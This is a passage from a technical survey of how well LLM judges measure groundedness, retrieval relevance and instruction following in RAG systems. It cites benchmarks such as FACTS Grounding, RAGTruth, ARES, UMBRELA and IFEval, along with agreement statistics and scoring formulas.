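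Under a stricter standard, an answer is grounded only if every claim that needs support has it. Google DeepMind uses this standard in its FACTS Grounding benchmark, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) graded every response, and a model's score was the share of its responses that each judge passed, averaged across the judges. The researchers used several judges to limit the effect of any judge's preference for its own output.

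A response can meet a strict groundedness standard by saying very little. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded in a financial report, but it's useless to someone who asked why revenue fell. The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and a response fails if all three decide it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

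The researchers tested seven judge prompts on 402 human-labeled responses to choose which to use. With a prompt that asked for one verdict on the whole response, the judges accepted 73% to 95% of the ungrounded responses, depending on the judge. With another that made them label every sentence and quote the text that supports it, they accepted 32% to 56%. Checking each sentence therefore helped the judges catch ungrounded responses, even though the final verdict still covered the whole response. It also made them reject more grounded responses. Claude rejected 35% of these with this prompt, so the researchers gave it a different one.

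*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and tested the new judges on 320 labeled responses. The table shows the error rates of all five judges with their chosen prompts, partly calculated from the precision and recall in the two papers. The first three judges in the table scored different responses from the last two, so the two groups' error rates are not directly comparable.

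| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 27% | 40% |

GPT-5 missed a third of the ungrounded responses, and more than half of the responses it rejected were grounded. Its overall accuracy was 72%. Passing every response would have been 79% accurate, because 79% of the responses were grounded.

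Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing grounded and ungrounded responses. A judge that passes every response scores 44 out of 100 on this measure. The original three judges scored low, at 53 to 60, and the two new ones scored 65 on the same responses.

The prompt mattered as much as the model. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5 passed 72% of the ungrounded responses and rejected 7% of the grounded ones. With a slightly modified prompt, it passed 32% of the ungrounded responses and rejected 27% of the grounded ones. The new prompt mostly made GPT-5 stricter, and a developer who tunes a judge's prompt on a few examples may also change its strictness without noticing.

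Small error rates on single sentences may explain some of the false alarms. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best judge, Qwen3 32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported sentences, independently of one another, it would reject 41% of fully grounded five-sentence answers (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

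High error rates also make the leaderboard's scores hard to interpret. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding leaderboard with 74%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69% to 70%. If the two judges made errors at the rates in the table, a model whose every response was grounded would score only 78%, and one with 80% grounded responses would score 71%. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the responses were ungrounded. These rates can't explain every score, because a model with no grounded responses would still score 42%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29%. Either the judges' errors vary between models or many of o4-mini's responses failed to address the request.

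### How closely do judges agree with people?

Researchers need human labels to measure a judge's errors, and one of the largest sets is RAGTruth, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024). Six models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarized news, producing 17,790 responses. Annotators marked the exact words that the source contradicted or didn't support. They marked words in 43% of all responses and in 14% of GPT-4's. Invented details were much more common than contradictions. After fine-tuning on this data, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model detected the errors about as well as methods that prompted GPT-4, which fits the MiniCheck result that a small trained checker can match a large general model.

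Raw agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge when most answers are grounded. If annotators and a judge each pass 80% of answers completely at random, they will still agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the annotators actually agree, and P_e is the share on which random verdicts would match, 68% in this example. If they actually agreed on 84% of answers, kappa would be 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

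A judge can match people closely on average while disagreeing with them about individual answers. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a chatbot that answers questions about a university's rules for postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 graded the groundedness of its answers from 0 to 2. The human average was 1.63 and the judge's was 1.67, but the judge gave the same grade as the human consensus on only 28 of 39 answers. The judge's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40, while pairs of human raters averaged 0.87.

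*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the Ragas score with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On 50 answers, the judge's scores were on average 0.02 and 0.06 higher than those of two experts. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and just over 0.77 with the judge's. A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in an expert's scores unexplained, so the paper's conclusion that these results confirm a judge can replace people in scoring individual answers seems too generous.

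Both samples are small, but the difference affects what a judge can be used for. A judge may be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, which requires only reliable averages, but blocking individual ungrounded answers requires a reliable verdict on each one.

Judges can do much better on narrow tasks. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked single claims from GPT-5.4's analyses of time series. For each claim, it had a reference to compare against and chose one of five fixed verdicts. Its faithfulness verdicts matched a human annotator's 98.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.917. A claim about a recorded trend is usually more clear-cut than one about what a policy implies, so the result is weak evidence of how the same judge would do on the exam chatbot.

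Not all results on judges' accuracy in RAG concern groundedness. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers, most of them from RAG setups. Both the judges and the human annotators compared each answer with a reference answer, and the judges' prompts did not include the source. One of the three prompts used to produce the answers supplied no source either. The study therefore measures how well judges recognize correct answers when given a reference answer.

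On that task, the best judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801, while Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.813, Gemma 3 27B 0.812 and Llama 3 70B 0.811. GPT-4.5 scored highest among the closed models, at 0.806. Larger models did not always score higher, since Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.790. Han and colleagues did not rely on correlation because a judge that consistently scores 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 can have a correlation of 0.95 with people and a kappa of only 0.45.

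### Planting a known contradiction

Human labels are expensive and can be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided some of the labeling by creating errors whose location they knew. They changed a fact in the passages given to the answering model, rather than editing its answer, so that the model would make the error in its own words. In one example, attendance in a women's basketball league rose by 48% in the original passages and by 35% in the altered ones. GPT-5.4 answered 35%, matching the altered passages, and the judges then graded its answer against the originals.

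GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions and each judged all the answers, without being told where the error was. The table shows how often the judges flagged an answer as containing an error. The rates are calculated from the paper's counts, pooled over 275 questions.

| What the answer did | Verdicts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the altered fact | 1,212 | 85% |
| Stated both the altered and the original fact | 135 | 65% |
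| Stated only the original fact | 42 | 0% |
| Reported that the passages were inconsistent | 54 | 91% |
| Refused or called the evidence insufficient | 400 | 38% |

The judges missed 15% of answers that stated the altered fact. These answers directly contradicted the source, and the altered fact was usually central to them. The judges did worse when an answer also included the correct fact, perhaps because they stopped checking once they found support for part of it. A human reviewer confirmed only six of nine apparent misses, so the true miss rate may be somewhat lower.

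Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best of the three judges. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, averaged 86, compared with 83 for each of the others. When the judges flagged an error, they cited one of the altered passages at least 94% of the time, so a person can easily check their verdicts. They were also no worse at catching errors in their own answers than in other models' answers.

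Many flags looked like false alarms because the answer had avoided the altered fact. The reviewer examined 25 of these and found that none were false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had caught a different error that the experiment's labels didn't cover. That result is much better than the false alarm rates on FACTS Grounding, but it comes from one reviewer and a targeted sample. The reviewer may also have been swayed by the judge's explanations, which is a risk in any study that starts from the judge's flags.

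The experiment probably makes the judges' task easier in one respect, because the original passages describe real events. A judge may have learned in training that attendance rose by 48%. It could then reach the same verdict from the source or from its training, and we can't tell from the results which it used.

### Errors that judges tend to make

The judge's own knowledge can lead it to pass claims that the source doesn't support. RAGTruth's annotators marked a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards as unsupported because the data didn't mention cards, even though the statement was probably true. A judge may pass it because most restaurants take cards. To prevent this, one of the FACTS Grounding prompts tells the judge not to use world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial". A developer can test for this problem by giving the judge a source with an invented fact, such as a fictional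 company's opening hours, and an answer that gives more typical hours.

Judges can also mistake a plausible inference for support. Tang and colleagues give an example from an interview about flight delays. One speaker says that airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labor problems. The other replies that weather is understandable but labor problems are within the airlines' control. A model summarized this as airlines arguing that both are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The summary captures the general tone, but the second speaker agreed that weather was a fair excuse. To catch the error, a judge has to treat the disagreement about weather as a separate claim and combine statements from two parts of the interview.

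Contradictions are harder to find than support, especially in long sources. Suppose the shop's policy runs to twelve pages and the last page excludes sale items from returns. The chatbot tells a customer that shoes bought in a sale can be returned within 30 days. The 30-day rule on the first page appears to support this, and the judge must read to the last page to find the exception. Splitting the policy into chunks makes this worse if the judge checks each chunk separately and accepts the best match, as MiniCheck does with multiple documents. Es and colleagues found that ChatGPT often struggled to find the crucial sentences in longer texts, though newer models handle long texts much better.

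Refusals are also hard to score. An answer such as "I can't help with that" contains no claims, so the faithfulness formula divides zero by zero and the software has to substitute some value. If that value is 1, a chatbot can get a perfect score by refusing every question. A refusal such as "The policy doesn't mention sale items" does make a claim, but the judge can verify it only by checking the whole policy. If the policy does mention sale items, the refusal is ungrounded. Many of the refusals that judges flagged in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment may have been of this kind, because the answering model received altered passages and the judge received the originals.

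Whether a refusal was appropriate is therefore a separate question from whether its claims are supported. FACTS Grounding handles the first question with its check on whether a response addresses the request. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests judges on 2,000 pairs of responses, and Selvam and Ghosh note that it covers refusals as well as faithfulness. Pairs are useful here because they can compare a justified refusal with a confident but unsupported answer, and a judge that only counts supported claims has no good way to choose between the two.

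Even a perfect judge of groundedness will pass an answer based on the wrong document. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, built a system that matches pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants with the conditions in the plants' permits. Depending on the retrieval method, between 0% and 58% of its reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. The Ragas faithfulness score for the full reports stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 because the reports accurately described the conditions the system had retrieved. Scoring one set of reports a second time gave 0.80 instead of 0.83, a difference almost as large as that range. The researchers caught the wrong citations with a simple rule that checked which plant each condition belonged to.

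### When people disagree about support

LLM judges disagree with people partly because people disagree with one another. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong. In Farinas and colleagues' study, the raters gave unanimous groundedness grades to 90% of the first set of answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.89. When they used the same scale to grade answers from another version of the same model, alpha was only 0.66, so no judge could agree closely with all the raters on those answers.

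Labels for whole answers may also hide errors in individual sentences. *Averaging Bias* argues that people's faithfulness labels for summaries do not reliably reflect the faithfulness of each sentence. If an annotator passes a summary because it is mostly right, a judge that correctly rejects its one bad sentence will appear wrong. Some of the false alarms in the FACTS Grounding tests could have this cause, although under the benchmark's definition a single unsupported claim is enough to reject a response.

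Clear rules reduce such disagreements, but different applications need different rules. An empty field may well mean "no" in a list of restaurant amenities, but in a patient's allergy record it may mean that nobody asked. Some fields in RAGTruth's restaurant data were empty, and several models treated an empty field as a "no", writing for example that a restaurant had no Wi-Fi. Niu and colleagues counted this as unsupported but gave it a separate tag so that other researchers could apply a different rule. For the same reason, they also tagged claims that were probably true but missing from the source.

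## What does a context relevance score measure?

A context relevance score grades the text that a RAG system retrieves for a question. The judge sees only the question and the retrieved text, not the answer. Groundedness checks can't replace this score, because an answer can be grounded in the wrong document, as happened with the permits of the two Dutch coke plants. But "relevant" can mean that the text has little padding, that it is on topic, or that it contains the answer, and a text can do well on one of these and badly on another.

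### Counting useful sentences

Es and colleagues consider retrieved text relevant to the extent that it contains only information needed for the answer. They wanted to penalize padding because long prompts cost more and models often miss information in the middle of them. Their formula is

CR = sentences the judge extracts / all sentences in the retrieved text

The prompt instructs the judge to copy out sentences that can "potentially help" answer the question. If the judge finds none, or concludes that the text can't answer the question, it returns "Insufficient Information".

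Suppose someone asks when a museum closes on Sundays. One search method returns a 20-sentence visitor guide that includes "On Sundays the museum closes at 4 p.m." The judge extracts only that sentence, so the score is 1/20, or 0.05. Another method returns two sentences: "The museum is open every day. It closes earlier at weekends." Neither gives the closing time, but if the judge extracts both as potentially helpful, the score is 2/2, or 1. A stricter judge would return "Insufficient Information", which counts as 0, but the visitor guide would still score only 0.05. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Academic Literature Navigation in Data Science* (2024), which describes a system evaluated with Ragas, also notes that the score depends heavily on the length of the retrieved text.

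Es and colleagues tested the formula by padding Wikipedia introductions with sentences from related pages. Human annotators preferred the higher-scoring version in 70% of cases. ChatGPT's ratings from 0 to 10 matched the annotators' preferences in 63% of cases, and its direct choices matched in 52%. The padded version was always longer, so a rule that picks the shorter text would probably have matched the annotators more often than any of the three methods.

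### Scoring the order of passages

The Ragas library now also offers context precision, which grades whole passages and rewards a system for ranking the relevant ones first. In the version that Jurkevicius and Hsu used, the judge marks each passage as relevant or not, and the software computes

CP = (1/R) Σ_k P_k × r_k

where r_k is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 otherwise, P_k is the share of the first k passages that are relevant, and R is the number of relevant passages retrieved. If a system returns four passages and those at ranks 1 and 3 are relevant, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the relevant ones are at ranks 3 and 4, it is 0.42.

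*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that divides by the number of retrieved passages instead of R. If two of four retrieved passages are relevant, the best possible order scores only 0.5. Scores from two systems are comparable only if both use the same formula.

Dividing by R means that irrelevant passages at the end of the list don't lower the score, so one relevant passage followed by nine irrelevant ones scores 1. The score is also 1 whenever the judge marks every passage as relevant, whatever their order. A lenient judge may therefore explain why context precision stayed between 0.93 and 1.00 for the coke plants, even with the search methods that led to many wrong citations.

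Neither formula shows whether the search missed a passage needed for the answer. Context recall can show this by measuring the share of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved text supports, but a deployed system rarely has a reference answer.

### Training a judge on the developer's own documents

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, trained small judges instead of relying on a general prompt. To grade context relevance, their method works as follows:

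1. A language model writes questions from the developer's documents. ARES discards a question if a search for it doesn't return its source passage first.
2. ARES pairs each remaining question with its source passage as a relevant example, and with other passages as irrelevant examples. Half of the irrelevant passages are random. The others come from the same document or resemble the source passage, which makes them harder to reject.
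3. A classifier with 304 million parameters learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart.
4. The classifier grades the RAG system's retrieved passages, and about 150 or more human labels are used to correct the average for its errors, with a statistical method that a later section covers.

For each of six datasets, the researchers built nine mock systems in which a known share of the passages, from 70% to 90%, was relevant. They compared the true ranking of the systems with the judges' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table averages the paper's results over the datasets. The GPT-3.5 judge used a few worked examples and the same statistical correction as ARES.

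| Judge | Passages graded correctly | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 23% | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 0.82 |
| ARES | 83% | 0.92 |

Ragas was less accurate than a coin flip at grading individual passages, but it ranked the systems almost as well as ARES did. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the difference in τ between ARES and Ragas amounts to the order of one pair. A low fraction such as 0.05 is misleading as a judgment of one passage, but the average fraction can still fall as a system retrieves more irrelevant text. If the researchers measured accuracy on these mock systems, ARES's 83% is only slightly better than the roughly 80% that a judge would have scored by calling every passage relevant.

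The judges also worked on English datasets other than the one they were trained on. They did not work on other languages, where τ was 0.33, or on computer code, where it was 0.28.

### Does the text contain enough to answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates relevance from sufficiency. Retrieved text is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant to the question of which country Ali lives in but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. By this definition, the museum's visitor guide is sufficient and the two-sentence passage is not, even though the Ragas formula scores the passage higher.

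The article with the wrong year for Ada Lovelace's death would count as sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A judge can therefore assign the label without knowing the right answer, which makes it usable in a live system.

The researchers labeled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, and made them difficult by including texts that mention the right names but don't answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labeled the same pairs, using a prompt with instructions to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them and return 1 or 0. With one worked example in the prompt, it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the example. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer matched the human labels 81% of the time.

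The next table shows how models responded to these questions, split by the human labels.

| Model | Sufficient: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

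When the text was insufficient, each of the four models declined to answer at least half of the questions, but three gave wrong answers to more than a third. This group has only 52 questions, so each question changes a result by about two percentage points. The models date from 2024.

On three larger datasets, where Gemini labeled whether the text was sufficient, the three strongest models correctly answered 33% to 61% of the questions labeled insufficient. Some of these answers came from training or from lucky guesses between two options, and some of the labels were wrong. A system that refuses whenever the text is insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. For Gemma on one dataset, this raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points when the system answered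 only the questions it scored highest, but on another dataset the label gave no improvement.

### Relevance grades in search evaluation

Search researchers have graded relevance for decades. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, human assessors grade the passages that search systems return, and these grades determine the systems' scores. UMBRELA, an open-source tool based on a method that Microsoft developed for Bing, uses GPT-4o to grade the passages instead. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer any part of the query, 2 if it answers at least part of the query, even if unclearly, and 3 if it also focuses on the query.

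*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA with TREC's assessors on 77 submissions from 19 teams. The researchers ranked the submissions by nDCG@20, which rewards placing highly graded passages near the top of the first 20, using UMBRELA's grades and then the assessors'. Over the 27 queries that the assessors graded without help from the tool, the two rankings had a τ of 0.89. When the researchers ranked the submissions on one query at a time, the average τ was only 0.55. Errors on single queries partly cancel when scores are averaged across queries, so UMBRELA's grades are much better for comparing systems than for judging one search.

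UMBRELA was also more lenient than the human assessors. Both gave the top grade of 3 to 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave a 3 to another 384 that the assessors graded 2. One query asked what the Roman general Marius had changed, and a passage described Marius without naming him. UMBRELA inferred who he was and graded the passage 3, while the assessor graded it irrelevant. Having people filter or edit UMBRELA's grades did not noticeably improve the rankings. The study had no second group of human assessors, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is normal between people.

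Small models grade more leniently. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the same four-point scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did and only 5% to 12% lower. Token probabilities did not reveal the errors. On one dataset, Qwen3 8B's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it did so wrongly. A judge that is equally lenient toward every system may still rank the systems correctly, but a developer who filters passages by its grades will let irrelevant ones through.

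### When a system learns from its judge

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that UMBRELA can replace manual grading for comparing systems. They argue that grading a passage and ranking it are the same task, so a developer can get high scores by building the judge into the search system and ranking passages by its grades.

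A team from Clarke's university had entered a submission designed to show this. The submission pooled results from 15 preliminary searches and ordered them by GPT-4o's judgments. UMBRELA ranked it 5th, while the human assessors ranked it 28th.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each submission's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's grades and the human ones. Among the top 60 submissions, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five, it was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs of submissions were in opposite orders. Twelve submissions scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 with the human grades.

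Even without reordering, τ was only 0.51 among the top 20 submissions. This is weaker evidence against the judge, because it is hard for anyone to rank close competitors from 27 queries. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) treats it as an open question whether LLM judges can reliably separate strong systems that differ only slightly.

The simulation also partly counters the objection, because reordering by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the submissions' scores under human grading. Learning from a judge can therefore make a search system better, but that judge can't measure the improvement afterwards. Evaluating a system only with judges it doesn't use may not solve this. The team's submission used different prompts from UMBRELA's and still gained an advantage, probably because both relied on GPT-4o. A set of human grades that nobody uses for tuning is a safer test.

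### Modeling retrieval and answers together

A RAG system can give a right answer after a failed search or a wrong one after a successful search. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, built a Bayesian model that estimates how often each combination occurs. It records whether the retrieved text contains all the required information, whether the system declines to answer, and whether the answer is right. From these it computes policy adherence, the share of questions on which the system either declines after a failed search or answers correctly after a successful one:

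adherence = P(search fails) × P(declines | search fails) + P(search succeeds) × P(answers correctly | search succeeds)

The researchers applied the model to 27 combinations of dataset, search method and language model. In one comparison using the same dataset and search method, Apertus 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B answered about 24% of the questions correctly, but their policy adherence was 16%, 41% and 50% respectively. The search failed on 65% of the questions. Qwen declined to answer 51% of those, while Apertus declined 4%. Policy adherence counts a right answer after a failed search as a failure, which suits a company that wants every answer to come from its documents but not one that just wants right answers.

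Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate and can use questions that have only some of the labels. This helps a developer decide which labels to pay for. Suppose people have fully labeled 100 questions and the developer can afford more labels. Labels for search success are usually better for estimating policy adherence, because software can detect refusals and only one of the four combinations of search success and refusal requires checking the answer. Labels for the answers are better for estimating how often answers are right.

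Adding labels from an LLM judge helped little. On questions that require two documents, GPT-4o-mini recognized 77% of successful searches but also accepted 17% to 19% of failed ones. For one search method, which succeeded 21% of the time, only about half of the judge's positive verdicts were right. Some of these errors may come from the reference labels, which count a search as failed unless it returns both designated documents, even if other text contains the answer. In a test with Apertus, adding 5,000 judge-labeled questions to 200 human-labeled ones narrowed the 95% range for policy adherence only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points and hardly changed the average error.

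## Can an LLM judge tell whether instructions were followed?

A grounded answer from the right document can still ignore the user's instructions. In the Ada Lovelace example, the user asked for only a year and the model wrote a sentence. A few lines of code could catch this, just as code can count words, check that an answer is valid JSON (a standard data format) or search for a required phrase.

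Other instructions need judgment, such as writing for children, keeping a respectful tone or staying within the scope of a question. One prompt often contains both kinds of instruction, so some benchmarks combine rule-based checks with an LLM judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to score semantic, business and legal requirements from 0 to 10 because simple rules can't check them.

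### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program instead of an LLM judge to check responses. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one of 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points or a ban on commas. IFBench, a harder benchmark from 2025, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

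An exact check can be too literal. Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. A simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold text. Zhou and colleagues report a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program tries removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. Dropping the first line removes openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also let a response over the word limit pass. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one.

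### Scoring a checklist

For instructions that need judgment, the usual method is a checklist. Someone splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, a judge answers each one, and the score is the share of yeses. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, wrote 2,250 such questions for 500 prompts and defined the score over the whole set as

DRFR = Σ r_ij / Σ m_i

where r_ij is 1 if the response to prompt i meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, and m_i is the number of requirements in prompt i. DRFR stands for decomposed requirements following ratio. Partial success counts as failure. If a prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one review has two sentences, the answer to "Is each review one sentence long?" is no.

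Suppose a shop gives its chatbot this prompt: "Reply to a customer whose order, number 4471, is late. Use at most 50 words, quote the order number, apologize, keep the tone formal, and do not promise a delivery date." The chatbot writes: "Dear customer, we sincerely apologize for the delay to order 4471. The courier has confirmed that your parcel will reach you by Friday. Thank you for your patience." The table compares this reply, which promises a delivery date, with a second one that doesn't but is 52 words long.

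| Requirement | Checker | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Program | Yes | No |
| Quotes the order number | Program | Yes | Yes |
| Apologizes | Judge | Yes | Yes |
| Formal tone | Judge | Yes | Yes |
| Promises no delivery date | Judge | No | Yes |
| Share met | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both replies score 0.8, but the first commits the shop to a date it may not be able to meet, while the second is two words too long. Weighting the requirements can give the replies different scores. If the last requirement counts five times as much as each of the others, the first reply scores 4/9 (0.44) and the second 8/9 (0.89). *TOWER* (2024) proposes a weighting scheme for InFoBench's questions, with GPT-4 Turbo helping to rank and score them. A developer can also make one requirement mandatory, so that any reply that breaks it fails.

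A stricter option is to pass a response only if it meets every requirement. IFEval also reports this measure, and GPT-4 fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts by the strict score. This rule would reject both replies to the late customer. It catches the broken promise but treats two extra words as equally serious.

Checklists make human grading more consistent. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 InFoBench prompts, once with a rating from 1 to 5 and once with a checklist. Their agreement on which of two models had done better, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.28 with the ratings and 0.53 with the checklist.

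GPT-4's answers to the checklist questions matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers, and cost $19, while the experts cost $1,416. But a judge that always answered yes might score nearly as well, since six models met 78% to 89% of the requirements when GPT-4 later graded them on the full benchmark.

The checklist can also be wrong, and a judge will not catch a breach of a requirement it leaves out. Experts wrote InFoBench's questions by hand. *XIFBench* (2025) had GPT-4o extract its questions from the prompts, and two annotators checked a 10% sample for completeness. OpenAI reports that its grader became more accurate when each prompt came with a brief rubric stating what counted as compliance, such as a single haiku and nothing else.

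### When the better-written answer disobeys

An LLM judge can miss that an answer breaks an instruction because the answer is otherwise good. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark that tests for this with 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that breaks the instruction often looks better.

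For each pair in the largest adversarial group, the researchers took two related instructions. A weak model answered the instruction used in the test, and a stronger model or a person answered the other. For example, if the test instruction is to write questions for a job candidate, the polished answer to the other instruction might give tips on conducting interviews. The researchers then discarded the pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

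With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the answer that followed the instruction in 73.1% of adversarial pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Adding general rules, such as prioritizing following the instruction, raised this to 80.8%. Having GPT-4 also reason before its verdict lowered accuracy to 76.6%, because it often reasoned its way to the more polished answer. The best prompt kept the rules and had GPT-4 write criteria for the task and its own reference answer, which raised accuracy to 82.8%. Human experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of these pairs. A later section covers judges' preferences for length and style.

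Current judges do better on LLMBar, though the prompt still matters. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports accuracies over all 419 pairs of 91.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 88.5% for the best decision model and 74.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Weighting Zeng and colleagues' 2023 results by the number of pairs gives GPT-4 about 76% with the plain prompt and 87% with the best one. That gain of about 11 percentage points is larger than the gap of about 4 points between GPT-4's best result and Opus 5.5's. Subramanian found that checklists raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker decision models but did not significantly help the strongest ones.

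A judge that accurately picks the better of two answers may still be unable to assess one answer alone. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to use LLMBar to test judgments of single answers in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. They found the benchmark unreliable for this because the preferred answer in a pair may still break an instruction.

### How often do judges find the violation?

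*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on individual requirements. It has 842 prompts, with an average of 5.4 requirements each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. People labeled whether each response met each requirement, except where a program could check this. The responses met 74.6% of the requirements.

The researchers gave 14 general models the checklist and asked for a verdict on every item. They also ranked several responses to the same prompt by the share of requirements met, and compared this ranking with the true order using Kendall's τ. They counted one response as better than another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more, so the ranking doesn't depend on which requirements matter most. The table shows selected results, with separate F1 scores for recognizing met and broken requirements.

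| Judge | F1, requirements met | F1, requirements broken | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The first column makes the judges look much more alike than they are. A judge that answered yes to everything would score roughly 0.85 in that column and 0 in the next. The judges differ mostly in how well they find violations, which is hard even for people, who score 0.744.

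*CompliBench* (2026) found the same weakness in customer-service dialogues, where GPT-5 did very well on compliant turns but was worse at detecting violations. A much smaller model trained for the task detected them better than GPT-5. Newer general models have not solved the problem. On a test covered in the next section, GPT-6 Sol reached 78.9% balanced accuracy on instruction violations and the best decision model reached 71.1%, where chance is 50%.

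Wen and colleagues also had judges compare whole responses without a checklist. Adding the checklist raised Gemini 3 Flash's τ from 0.513 to 0.572 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.288 to 0.395. With a checklist, the judge doesn't have to find the requirements in a long prompt. People had corrected these checklists, so lists written by a model alone may help less.

### Why judges miss violations

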